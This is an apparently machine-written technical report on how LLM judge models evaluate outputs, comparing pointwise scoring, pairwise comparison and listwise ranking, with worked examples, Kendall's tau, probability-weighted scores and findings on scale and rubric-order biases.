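# Scoring model outputs one at a time or ranking them together: judge models, Borda points and what each method loses

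## The two ways of asking, and an example to follow

A judge model is a language model prompted to assess its own outputs or those of other models. The prompt normally contains the original request, one or more answers to it, and the criteria to apply. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical criteria. The judge model returns a score, a preference or a ranking, sometimes with a short explanation.

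A judge model can score answers one at a time, or it can see several together and rank them. Scores can be averaged directly, but rankings first have to be converted into numbers, usually Borda points, which give each answer one point for every answer ranked below it. The two methods often agree, but they lose different information and can pick different winners.

Judge models are popular because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, that have no reference answer and that no simple program can check. It uses GPT-4 as the judge and compares GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans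 agreed with each other.

The practice then spread fast. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used judge models before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the survey period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings, which is a little worrying, because a judge that works well on one task may not work on the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely with the task, the wording of the grading criteria and the choice of model.

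### Three formats

A *candidate* is one output being judged, usually one system's answer to one prompt. The *candidate set* is the group of candidates the judge sees in one call. The *pool* is everything being compared, whether or not the judge ever sees it all at once.

Suppose four systems have each explained to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue.

In **pointwise scoring**, the judge sees one candidate and gives it a number or grade. The prompt might be "Rate this explanation from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity", and the judge might reply "7". The judge doesn't see the other three explanations in that call.

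In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, the prompt is "Which explanation is better, 1 or 2, or are they equally good?" and the reply is "2". This reply doesn't indicate whether both explanations were excellent or both were useless.

In **listwise ranking**, the judge sees three or more candidates and ranks them from best to worst. For example, if the prompt is "Put these four explanations in order, best first", the judge might reply "3, 1, 4, 2".

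In pairwise comparison, as in listwise ranking, the judge sees outputs together. A ranking of four candidates also gives a result for each of the six pairs. But six separate pairwise calls don't always give a consistent ranking, because the first explanation can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first.

The formats also differ in how many calls they need. Four candidates take four pointwise calls, six pairwise calls or one listwise call. Twenty candidates take 190 pairwise calls, while the listwise format needs either one very long prompt or several shorter lists that must then be combined. Zheng and colleagues considered this growth the main drawback of pairwise comparison. They also warned that pointwise scoring may miss small differences between two particular answers, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge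 model changes. Showing candidates together has its own weakness, position bias, in which a candidate's place in the prompt affects the judgment.

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave several strong judge models the same material in all three formats. They converted the pointwise scores into the pairwise and listwise verdicts those scores implied, then compared these with the verdicts the judges gave directly. Pointwise scores matched direct pairwise comparisons 88.7% of the time on average, and matched direct rankings equally often. Pairwise and listwise verdicts matched each other 95% of the time. Weaker judges were less consistent across formats. With a capable judge, then, scoring candidates alone instead of comparing them changes roughly one verdict in nine, a larger effect than switching between pairwise and listwise comparison. That difference matters little when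 one system is plainly better, but it could easily decide a close contest.

### What the result is for

Which format suits a job depends on what somebody means to do with the judgments, and three uses come up again and again.

Some evaluations compare systems over many prompts, for instance to decide which of four chatbots to deploy. The judgments on single prompts then matter only for their contribution to the total. Random errors on individual prompts partly cancel out, but it has to make sense to add the results across prompts. It also matters whether the total should reflect how much better one system was, or only how often it was better.

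Another use is choosing the best answer to one prompt. A system generates several candidates, a judge picks one, and the user sees only that one. The judge has to rank the best candidate first, but it can confuse the third-best with the fourth, and a score of 7 doesn't have to mean the same thing from one prompt to another.

Some translation systems already work this way, using an automatic evaluator to re-rank their own drafts, which can bias later comparisons between systems. The organisers of WMT, a yearly evaluation of machine translation, cautioned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic rankings may favour such systems. A system that has chosen its output to score well with one evaluator has an advantage with similar evaluators. Whatever the cause, automatic rankings can differ widely from human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General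 Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the top systems.

The remaining use is rewarding a model in training. The model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Every answer needs a number, including the bad ones, and the sizes of the differences between the numbers can affect what the model learns. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judgments as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scores as particularly important where a number must have a fixed meaning, such as in reward modelling and grading students' work. This distinction is a fair starting point, but it isn't strict, because people have long trained reward models on rankings.

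### The same choice with human judges

Machine translation evaluation has switched between scoring and ranking more than once. In the first WMT campaign, in 2006, people rated translations on a scale. The organisers mainly wanted to know which system was better, so they soon moved to comparisons. For many years, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), evaluators ranked up to five translations of a sentence against each other. The number of pairs to cover grew with the square of the number of systems, and the campaign went back to scoring. The organisers ran both methods in parallel in 2016, and in 2017 they adopted "direct assessment", in which a person sees one translation per screen and scores it from 0 to 100. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons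 for the choice: direct assessment measures absolute quality, and crowd workers can do it under quality control. The change had little effect on the final standings. For translation into English, system scores from the two methods correlated at between 0.920 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. By 2025 most WMT annotators were using a protocol that combines direct assessment with marking the errors in the text. OpenAI used rankings when it collected human preferences for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time to speed up the work. Each ranking supplied every pair it contained, from 6 pairs for four answers up to 36 for nine, and OpenAI trained its reward model on those pairs. The labellers also rated overall quality from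 1 to 7.

Bojar and colleagues noted that people scoring one translation per screen still adjust their use of the scale to the general quality of what they have been reading. A judge model that starts each call afresh has no earlier outputs to adjust to, so what was learned from human scorers only partly applies to it.

It is still useful to know how seeing a rival output affects careful human readers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators assess the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. They measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For English to German, agreement was 0.23 with one translation at a time, 0.36 with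 side-by-side error marking, and 0.24 with choosing the better translation. The Chinese to English figures were closer, at 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Choosing the better translation therefore added very little agreement over marking errors one translation at a time, but Song and colleagues estimated that it cost about a third less.

Side-by-side marking had a clearer effect on consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, annotators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67% of the time if they saw them together. Much of the apparent difference between two separately scored texts may therefore come from faults that the reader caught in one and missed in the other. All three methods still gave stable rankings of the systems.

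### Four systems, five prompts

The rest of this report uses the example below, in which four systems, A to D, have each answered five prompts. The numbers are invented and represent the true quality of each answer, from 0 to 100. In practice, true quality is unknown, and experimenters generally use human ratings instead. Knowing it here lets us see exactly what information each method keeps and loses.

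| Prompt | A | B | C | D | True order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 57 | 51 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 92 | 62 | 56 | 52 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | 88 | 61 | 57 | 50 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | 71 | 74 | 73 | 72 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | 76 | 79 | 78 | 77 | B, C, D, A |

System A leads the runner-up by 27 to 30 points on prompts 1 to 3. On prompts 4 and 5 it comes last, but only one point behind D and three behind the winner. The last column omits these margins, so A's last place on prompt 4 looks as bad as D's last place on prompt 1, where D is 39 points behind the best answer.

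B beats C on all five prompts, by one to six points, and C beats D on all five as well. Only A's position relative to the others changes from prompt to prompt.

Someone who only wants the best answer to each prompt would pick A three times and B twice. But a wrong pick loses much more quality on some prompts than on others. Picking B over A on prompt 1 loses 30 points, while the worst possible pick on prompt 4 loses three.

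### Measuring how well two orders agree

To test a judge that returns orders, one needs a number for how close its order comes to the true one, or to a human one. The usual choice is Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of items and takes the share of pairs that the two orders place alike, minus the share that they place oppositely:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (all pairs)

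Tau (τ) is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the two orders agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, which is often easier to interpret than τ.

The true order for prompt 1 is A, B, C, D. Suppose a judge returns A, C, B, D. Four items make six pairs, and the judge orders five of them correctly, reversing only B and C. So τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

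If the judge instead returns B, C, D, A, the three pairs without A are still right and the three pairs with A are all wrong, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. But B, C, D, A is the true order on prompt 4, so a perfect judge's orders on prompts 1 and 4 would have a tau of zero with each other. This is why we have to compare a judge with the reference on each prompt before averaging.

Tau weights all pairs equally. A judge that returned B, A, C, D on prompt 1 would score 0.67, the same as the judge that swapped B and C, although A and B are thirty points apart and B and C are only three. Experimenters who care mostly about the winner often also report top-1 agreement, which is how often the judge's first choice matches the reference's. On prompt 1, the judge that swapped B and C still picks the same winner as the reference, but the one that put B above A does not.

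## Scoring each output alone

Pointwise scoring is easy to set up. The evaluator writes criteria for a good answer, picks a scale, asks the judge model to score each candidate in a separate call, reads a number from each reply and averages the numbers for each system. Most of the difficulties come from picking the scale and reading the number, although both steps look trivial.

### The procedure

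The criteria can be a single line, such as "accuracy and clarity for a ten-year-old", or a full *rubric*, which describes what earns each score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical layout. The prompt gives the task, the user's request, the response, sometimes a reference answer worth 5, and then a one-line description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback, then gives a whole-number score.

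If there are several criteria, the judge can score them all in one call or take a separate call for each. One call is cheaper, but a good overall impression then tends to raise every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and found that separate calls halved this effect.

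The usual scales are 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. In the running example, four systems and five prompts make 20 calls. A system's result is then its average over the prompts:

system score = (sum of its scores on all prompts) / (number of prompts)

Suppose the judge measures true quality exactly but has to give a whole number from 1 to 10, so it divides the true quality by ten and rounds.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
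|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Mean** | **8.4** | **6.6** | **6.6** | **6.0** |

The true averages, on the 100-point scale, are 83.4 for A, 67.2 for B, 64.2 for C and 60.4 for D. The scores reflect A's big lead about right, and A's last places on prompts 4 and 5 rightly have little effect on them. But B and C tie in the scores, although B is better on every prompt. More prompts like these wouldn't separate them, since rounding removes the gap on each one. Rounding can also exaggerate a gap. C's true lead over D is 3.8 points, but its lead in the scores is equivalent to 6.

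Someone who wants the best answer to each prompt gets A on the first three prompts and a four-way tie on the other two. Picking at random from those ties lowers quality by at most three points, so they matter little. The tie between B and C matters more if the goal is to decide which system ranks second.

### What a separate score keeps

A score shows how good an answer is in absolute terms. All four answers to prompt 4 get a 7, so the reader can see that they are all decent, and someone who only publishes answers scoring 7 or more can publish all four. The scores also don't depend on which other systems are in the pool. Adding a fifth system would take five more calls and wouldn't change the existing averages. In principle, readers can also compare scores from different months or different prompts.

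Scores from separate calls are less comparable than they look, because the judge has to decide again in each call what a 7 means. Different judges also apply very different standards. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school exam. All 12 judges still tracked the human grades about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, because marking everyone down by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

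Changing the version of a judge has a similar effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and the scores shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points. A school that upgraded its judge between two terms could have mistaken such a shift for a large decline in its pupils' work. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, since one model became unavailable partway through the study. The remedy is to have the judge score some essays that humans have already graded, and correct for the difference. Between 30 and 100 such essays removed most of the error that this kind of correction can remove, and the false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1. Absolute scores are therefore usable only after someone has calibrated them against a source outside the judge.

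### Two ways to read the number

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. When the judge reaches the place for the score, it may put 60% on "6", 35% on "5" and 5% on "7". The simplest reading takes the most likely token, here 6. The alternative is the *probability-weighted mean*, which multiplies each possible score *k* by its probability *p(k)*, adds up the products and divides by the total probability on score tokens:

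S = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

B's and C's answers to prompt 1 have true qualities of 60 and 57. Suppose the judge's probabilities are as follows.

| | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | Most likely | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6 | 5.7 |

The most likely score is 6 for both, but their means differ because the judge assigned a higher probability to a 5 for C. Two answers will rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, so using the mean eliminates almost all ties.

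The division at the end corrects for any probability the judge gives to words instead of numbers. If 10% of its probability for B had gone to words, B's mean without the division would drop from 6.0 to 5.4, and C would overtake it for a reason unrelated to quality. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, criticize G-Eval, an earlier method that also used weighted scores, for leaving out this division.

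Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested how much using a weighted mean helps. They collected answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts, had GPT-5-mini rank them, and checked how closely each judge's scores reproduced that ranking (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation). With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ordinary scores from 1 to 10 reached 0.30 and weighted means reached 0.45. For Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, the figures were 0.40 and 0.48. Because the reference ranking came from GPT-5-mini, these figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with human taste.

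Nearly all of the gain is in ordering the outputs. When Girrbach and colleagues correlated the scores with ratings from people and from GPT-4, the mean did no better than the plain number for Llama (0.60 against 0.61) and hardly better for Selene-1. This makes sense if the mean helps mainly by breaking ties, since a tie leaves a comparison undecided but barely affects a correlation.

Averaging scores by their token probabilities doesn't work with every judge. Qwen3 14B fell from 0.40 to −0.15, slightly worse than no information, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to badly calibrated probabilities. Prometheus, another specialised judge, didn't reply with a bare number, so it gave no usable means. Some models write "10" as "1" followed by "0", so the probability on "1" mixes the worst score with the best. If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, as some don't, the user can only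 call the judge many times with some randomness and average the replies.

### Crowding near the top

Real judges mostly use only part of the scale, unlike the judge in the running example. Girrbach and colleagues gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 10, some of the best judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

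When a judge gives most outputs the same few scores, many pairs tie. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5%, and scored the rejected answer higher in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of pairs on the same scale. Moving to a scale from 1 to 10 cut Llama 70B's ties to 27.1%. About three-quarters of the broken ties favored the preferred answer, so the judge could distinguish some of these answers, but the shorter scale was too coarse to show it.

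The problem persists with newer judges and newer candidates. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence in 988 cases, and had a judge score the results from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the assessments were 4.0 or higher, and within each field all the models' average scores fell within one point of each other. When the same judge compared the proposals in pairs, the models' ratings spanned hundreds of points, though the ratio between the two spreads means little because they are in different units. The two methods also ranked the models differently, with a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field.

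Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Zhong and colleagues think that when no single right answer exists, it is easier for a judge to rate one proposal above another than to give a low score. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them. The choice of judge also matters. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a study of research-level mathematics, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that scores from Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used the whole range.

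Scores crowded near the top of the scale can still distinguish systems over many outputs. *ConVAWG* (2026), which generates synthetic conversations about violence against women and girls for research, pooled 171,155 ratings from four judges, and 57.5% of them were 5 out of 5. In one comparison of how human the dialogue seemed, the best-rated system still got a 5 for 50.7% of its dialogues, GPT-5.2 for 41.4% and DeepSeek-V4 for 27.1%. The scores would be much less useful for choosing between two particular dialogues, since two ratings drawn at random from the pool would both be 5 about a third of the time.

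### Asking the same question again

If the judge picks its tokens with some randomness, the same answer can get a different score on the next call. Girrbach and colleagues scored every answer ten times. The steadiest judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40% to 50% of the time.

An inconsistent score does the most harm when someone uses it to choose one output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which a system transcribed each of 39 tables in eight successive versions, and a judge scored all 312 versions three times. The judge gave 68.6% of the versions the same score all three times, but the set of top-scoring versions was the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

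Turning off a judge model's randomness, so that it always gives its most likely score, makes its scores repeatable but may not make them more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested this with three judges that had to say whether a summary was consistent with its source. With randomness on, agreement between repeated runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verdicts given without randomness matched human labels no better than those from a single random run. A majority vote over three random runs matched the labels better than a single run did, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

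Some of the randomness is useful. If a judge scores one answer sometimes 5 and sometimes 6, but always gives another a 6, averaging several calls shows a difference that the most likely score hides. This is a slow way to compute the probability-weighted mean. When Xu and colleagues sampled scores from Qwen3.5-9B and averaged them, the model's correlation with human ratings of short stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31.

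Son and colleagues made 64 calls for each candidate on a 10-point scale and found that the mean of eight calls was, on average, within half a point of the mean of all 64. Half a point is more than the true 0.3-point gap between B and C in the running example, so eight calls on one prompt couldn't reliably tell them apart. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise further, though not always enough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, repeated its judgments ten times on 200 items per task. The remaining uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

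Averaging repeated scores of the same output can only remove errors that vary from call to call. If a judge scores an output 100 points too low every time, the average of a thousand calls will also be 100 points too low.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge model can score answer X higher than answer Y, then prefer Y when it compares the two directly. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. On a 1-to-5 scale, scores conflicted with comparisons on 23.32% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 27.95% for GPT-4o and 36.65% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

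These figures include ties as well as reversals. A pair also counts as a conflict if the two scores are equal but the comparison picks a winner, or if the scores differ but the comparison is a tie. Equal scores are common, so ties could account for much of the total. This may also be why the rate is so much higher than the one in nine that Sun and colleagues found with stronger judges.

Wang and colleagues blame the coarse scale. They prove that two sets of probabilities can give the same whole-number score but different weighted means, as with B and C above. The mean can therefore preserve a difference that the whole-number score hides, but it still loses some information, since a judge certain of a 4 and a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 have the same mean. Their method, TrustJudge, has the judge score out of 100, then converts the weighted mean back to the original scale. Conflicts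 fell to 14.89% for Llama 3.1 70B and to 22.60% for GPT-4o. For the Llama model, taking the mean on the old five-point scale cut the rate to 17.08%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the longer scale.

Quite a few conflicts remain, and some of them probably aren't measurement failures. A judge that sees two answers together can detect that one leaves out something the other includes. If the judge misses that omission when scoring the answers separately, no way of reading the scores will recover it.

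### The choice of scale

A judge model's score can depend on the range of numbers it is given, although people usually treat ranges as interchangeable and convert a 4 out of 5 to 80 out of 100. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range, keeping the answers, criteria and judge the same, and converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini was the main judge. Across the 12 other ranges, 14.2% of the scores differed from those given on a range of 0 to 5 by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

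Some of those ranges are bizarre, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but ordinary ones also affected scores. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved one score in five by more than 10 points, which is more than rounding to whole numbers would cause. Across the benchmarks, tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, were more sensitive to the range than tasks with a checkable answer.

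As a judge, GPT-5-mini seems to choose a familiar round number near the top of the scale instead of working out how far along the scale an answer belongs. On the 0–5 scale it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge that an excellent answer should get the maximum reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard.

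Stronger judges were generally less affected by the choice of scale. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The main experiment scored only one model's answers, so it is evidence about the level of the scores but not about which system would win. Still, an 85 in one study may not be comparable to an 85 in another if the original scales differed.

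### The order of the rubric

A judge that sees only one candidate can't favour the one that comes first, but its prompt still contains lists whose order matters. Xu and colleagues compare choosing a score from a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six judges a five-point rubric in ten different orders, with each score appearing in each position equally often. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

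The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When the judge scored coherence, fluency and other qualities in a single call, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 on a five-point scale.

The effect doesn't entirely cancel out between candidates, even though they normally all face the same rubric in the same order. With four candidates per prompt, Xu and colleagues compared the winner under the standard order of scores with the winner after averaging over the ten orders. The winner changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of those changes probably matter little, because many candidates have nearly equal scores and a small disturbance is enough to change the winner. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its winner on 21% to 38% of prompts.

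Telling the judge to ignore the order of the rubric's options made almost no difference, and rewriting the list as prose made the bias worse. Shuffling the options worked better. Averaging scores over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while ten calls with the same order gave 8%. For five of the six judges, the bias was lowest with three or five options, and for Gemma-3-27B it roughly doubled between five and nine. This conflicts with the advice to use a finer scale to avoid ties. One way to reduce both bias and ties is to keep a short rubric, shuffle its options over a few calls and average the scores.

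## Ranking several outputs in one call

An evaluator who uses listwise ranking doesn't have to choose a scale or interpret a number, but does have to prepare the prompt more carefully and check that the reply is a valid ranking.

### The procedure

Suppose a judge has to rank the four systems' answers to prompt 1. The evaluator removes anything that reveals which system wrote which answer, then shuffles the answers and labels them "Answer 1" to "Answer 4". The judge's prompt contains the original request, the criteria, the labelled answers and an instruction to list all four labels from best to worst. A program checks the reply and converts the labels back into system names. If the shuffled order was C, A, D, B, the reply "2, 4, 1, 3" means the ranking A, B, C, D.

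*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026) followed these steps with five models. Each model answered 25 prompts and ranked all five answers to each prompt, including its own. Khan asked for plain text, since a model's usual formatting can identify it, and shuffled the answers separately for each judge so that no answer always appeared in the same position. A judge may still recognise its own style, so removing names makes favouritism harder but doesn't rule it out.

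A judge given several criteria has to combine them into one ranking. Khan listed relevance, correctness, clarity and conciseness, and left the weighting to the judge. The prompt in *Rank4Gen* (2026) instead tells the judge to compare each candidate's answer with a standard answer first, and to consider the reasoning only when two answers are equally good. These instructions rule out placing a well-argued wrong answer above a badly argued correct one.

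### When the reply isn't a valid order

With four candidates labeled 1 to 4, the reply "2, 4, 1" leaves out a label, "2, 4, 2, 3" repeats one, and "2, 4, 5, 3" includes one that doesn't exist. Requiring the list to contain every label exactly once catches all three errors.

Much of the experience with invalid lists comes from search, where language models sort documents by their relevance to a query. *RankVicuna* (2023) and *RankZephyr* (2023) both classify bad replies by error: wrong format, repeated labels or missing labels. The software package *RankLLM* (2025) counts these errors automatically. Early failures were common. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) reports that very few replies from FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, were usable. GPT-4 failed only occasionally, and according to *RankZephyr*, most of its failures were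 refusals to rank.

Current models rarely give invalid replies when ranking short lists. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked 52,097 sets of eight candidates from one exam benchmark, and every reply was valid.

An evaluator still needs a rule for failed or incomplete rankings. *Likert or Not* (2025), another study of search, retries a failed call up to three times and then puts any missing document last. This rule would be harsh for comparing systems. If the judge mistakenly omitted A on prompt 1, the best answer would rank below D. Discarding the whole list is fairer, unless the failures are concentrated on certain prompts, as refusals may well be.

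### Ties and pairwise verdicts

Khan didn't allow ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, told the judge to break them randomly. Strict orders are easy to process, but they can hide uncertainty. On prompt 4, neighbouring answers are only one point apart. A judge that can't detect such small differences has to return an arbitrary order, which looks the same as a confident one. Repeating the call with the answers shuffled may expose this, because an arbitrary order is likely to change.

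Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings of four candidates from 24 to 75. The judge can then give candidates the same rank when it finds no difference between them, but it can also use ties to avoid hard decisions. When Wang, Zhang and Choi added a tie option to pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.6% for GPT-4o and from 80.0% to 78.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, they measured accuracy only on pairs where the human raters unanimously preferred one answer, so a tie could never be fully right, and the result is only weak evidence about how a tie option affects judgments of equally good answers.

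The evaluator can also ask for pairwise verdicts before the list. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two prompts on sets of six or seven answers. One asked for the order directly. The other named every pair, 21 of them for seven answers, and told the judge to give a winner or a tie for each before writing the order. The verdicts make the reply longer, but they show ties and circular preferences that a strict list hides. With GPT-4o, the only judge they tested on lists, the direct list was more accurate but more affected by the positions of the answers in the prompt. They suspect that writing out the verdicts, like writing out reasoning, can commit a judge to one view too early.

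### Soft preferences from the label probabilities

A ranked list shows that one candidate beat another, but not how sure the judge was. One could compute the probability of every possible order, but eight candidates have 40,320 orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi use only the probabilities the judge produces while writing a single list. Before filling each place in the list, the judge assigns a probability to each candidate's label. Suppose the judge ranks three candidates as follows.

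| Place | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Label written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To compare candidates *i* and *j* at place *r*, take the share of their combined probability that belongs to *i*:

preference for i over j at place r = p_r(i) / (p_r(i) + p_r(j))

Then average this over all the places up to and including the one where the judge writes *i* or *j*. Here that gives three *soft preferences*:

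- 1 over 2: 0.50/0.90 = 0.56
- 1 over 3: 0.50/0.60 = 0.83
- 2 over 3: (0.40/0.50 + 0.70/1.00)/2 = 0.75

The list "1, 2, 3" shows candidate 1's two wins in the same way, although its win over candidate 2 was close to a coin toss. On MT-Bench, soft preferences from direct lists picked the better answer about as accurately as the written order did, but had a lower mean squared error (0.133 compared with 0.168), a measure that penalises confident mistakes most.

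A soft preference measures the judge's confidence, not the difference in quality. On prompt 4, a very good judge could be 99% sure that B is better than C, even though they are only one point apart.

*FIRST* (2024) trains a search model so that the label probabilities at the first output position give the whole order, and the model doesn't have to write out the list. It uses letters as labels because models often split numbers above 9, such as "10", into several tokens.

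### What the judge gains, and what the order leaves out

A judge that sees all the candidates together can apply one standard to them. If it is unusually strict in one call, it is strict with all four, and their order doesn't change. It can also detect small differences. A perfect ranking judge puts B above C on all five prompts, where the rounded scores tied them. How well a real judge does this depends on its ability, because comparing seven long answers is harder than grading one. Wang, Zhang and Choi expect the extra context to help only if the judge is capable enough to use it.

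The ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between candidates, such as A's 30-point lead on prompt 1. It also doesn't show how good the candidates are, so a judge could return the same order even if all four answers were useless.

In Khan's results, the five models' average ranks ran from 2.33 for Mistral to 3.49 for Claude, with higher numbers better. The mean of these averages is 3.0, as it would be for any five models, because the numbers from 1 to 5 average 3. If all five models improved equally, these results would not change.

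One remedy is to ask for scores in the same call. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 four answers at a time and asked for a ranking by factual reliability. The judge also had to give each answer a score from 0 to 100 and a short reason, and to flag major factual errors, unsupported details and appropriate expressions of uncertainty. An evaluator can then see whether the judge found a major error in the top-ranked answer. But because the judge sees all the answers together, a new answer in the list could change the scores of the others, which can't happen when each answer is scored separately.

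### Counting the information

Four grades can hold more information than a ranking of the same four candidates. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four candidates have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a strict ranking holds at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Four grades on a ten-point scale have 10,000 possible combinations, so they hold at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

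By this count, the four grades hold almost three times as much information as a ranking, but they reach 13.3 bits only if the judge uses all ten grades equally often. Suppose it gives an 8 to 70% of answers, a 7 to 15% and a 9 to 15%, which is roughly how some real judges behave. Each grade then holds about 1.2 bits, and four grades hold 4.7, barely more than a ranking. On prompt 4, the pointwise judge gave all four answers a 7, so its grades don't show which one is best.

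Noise also reduces this figure. Suppose a judge uses all ten grades equally, but its grade is one too high or too low a quarter of the time. The steadiest judges in Girrbach and colleagues' tests departed from their usual score roughly that often. If we ignore the ends of the scale, about 1.1 bits of each grade are noise, and the total falls from 13.3 bits to about 9. A judge that also gives mostly high grades loses much more.

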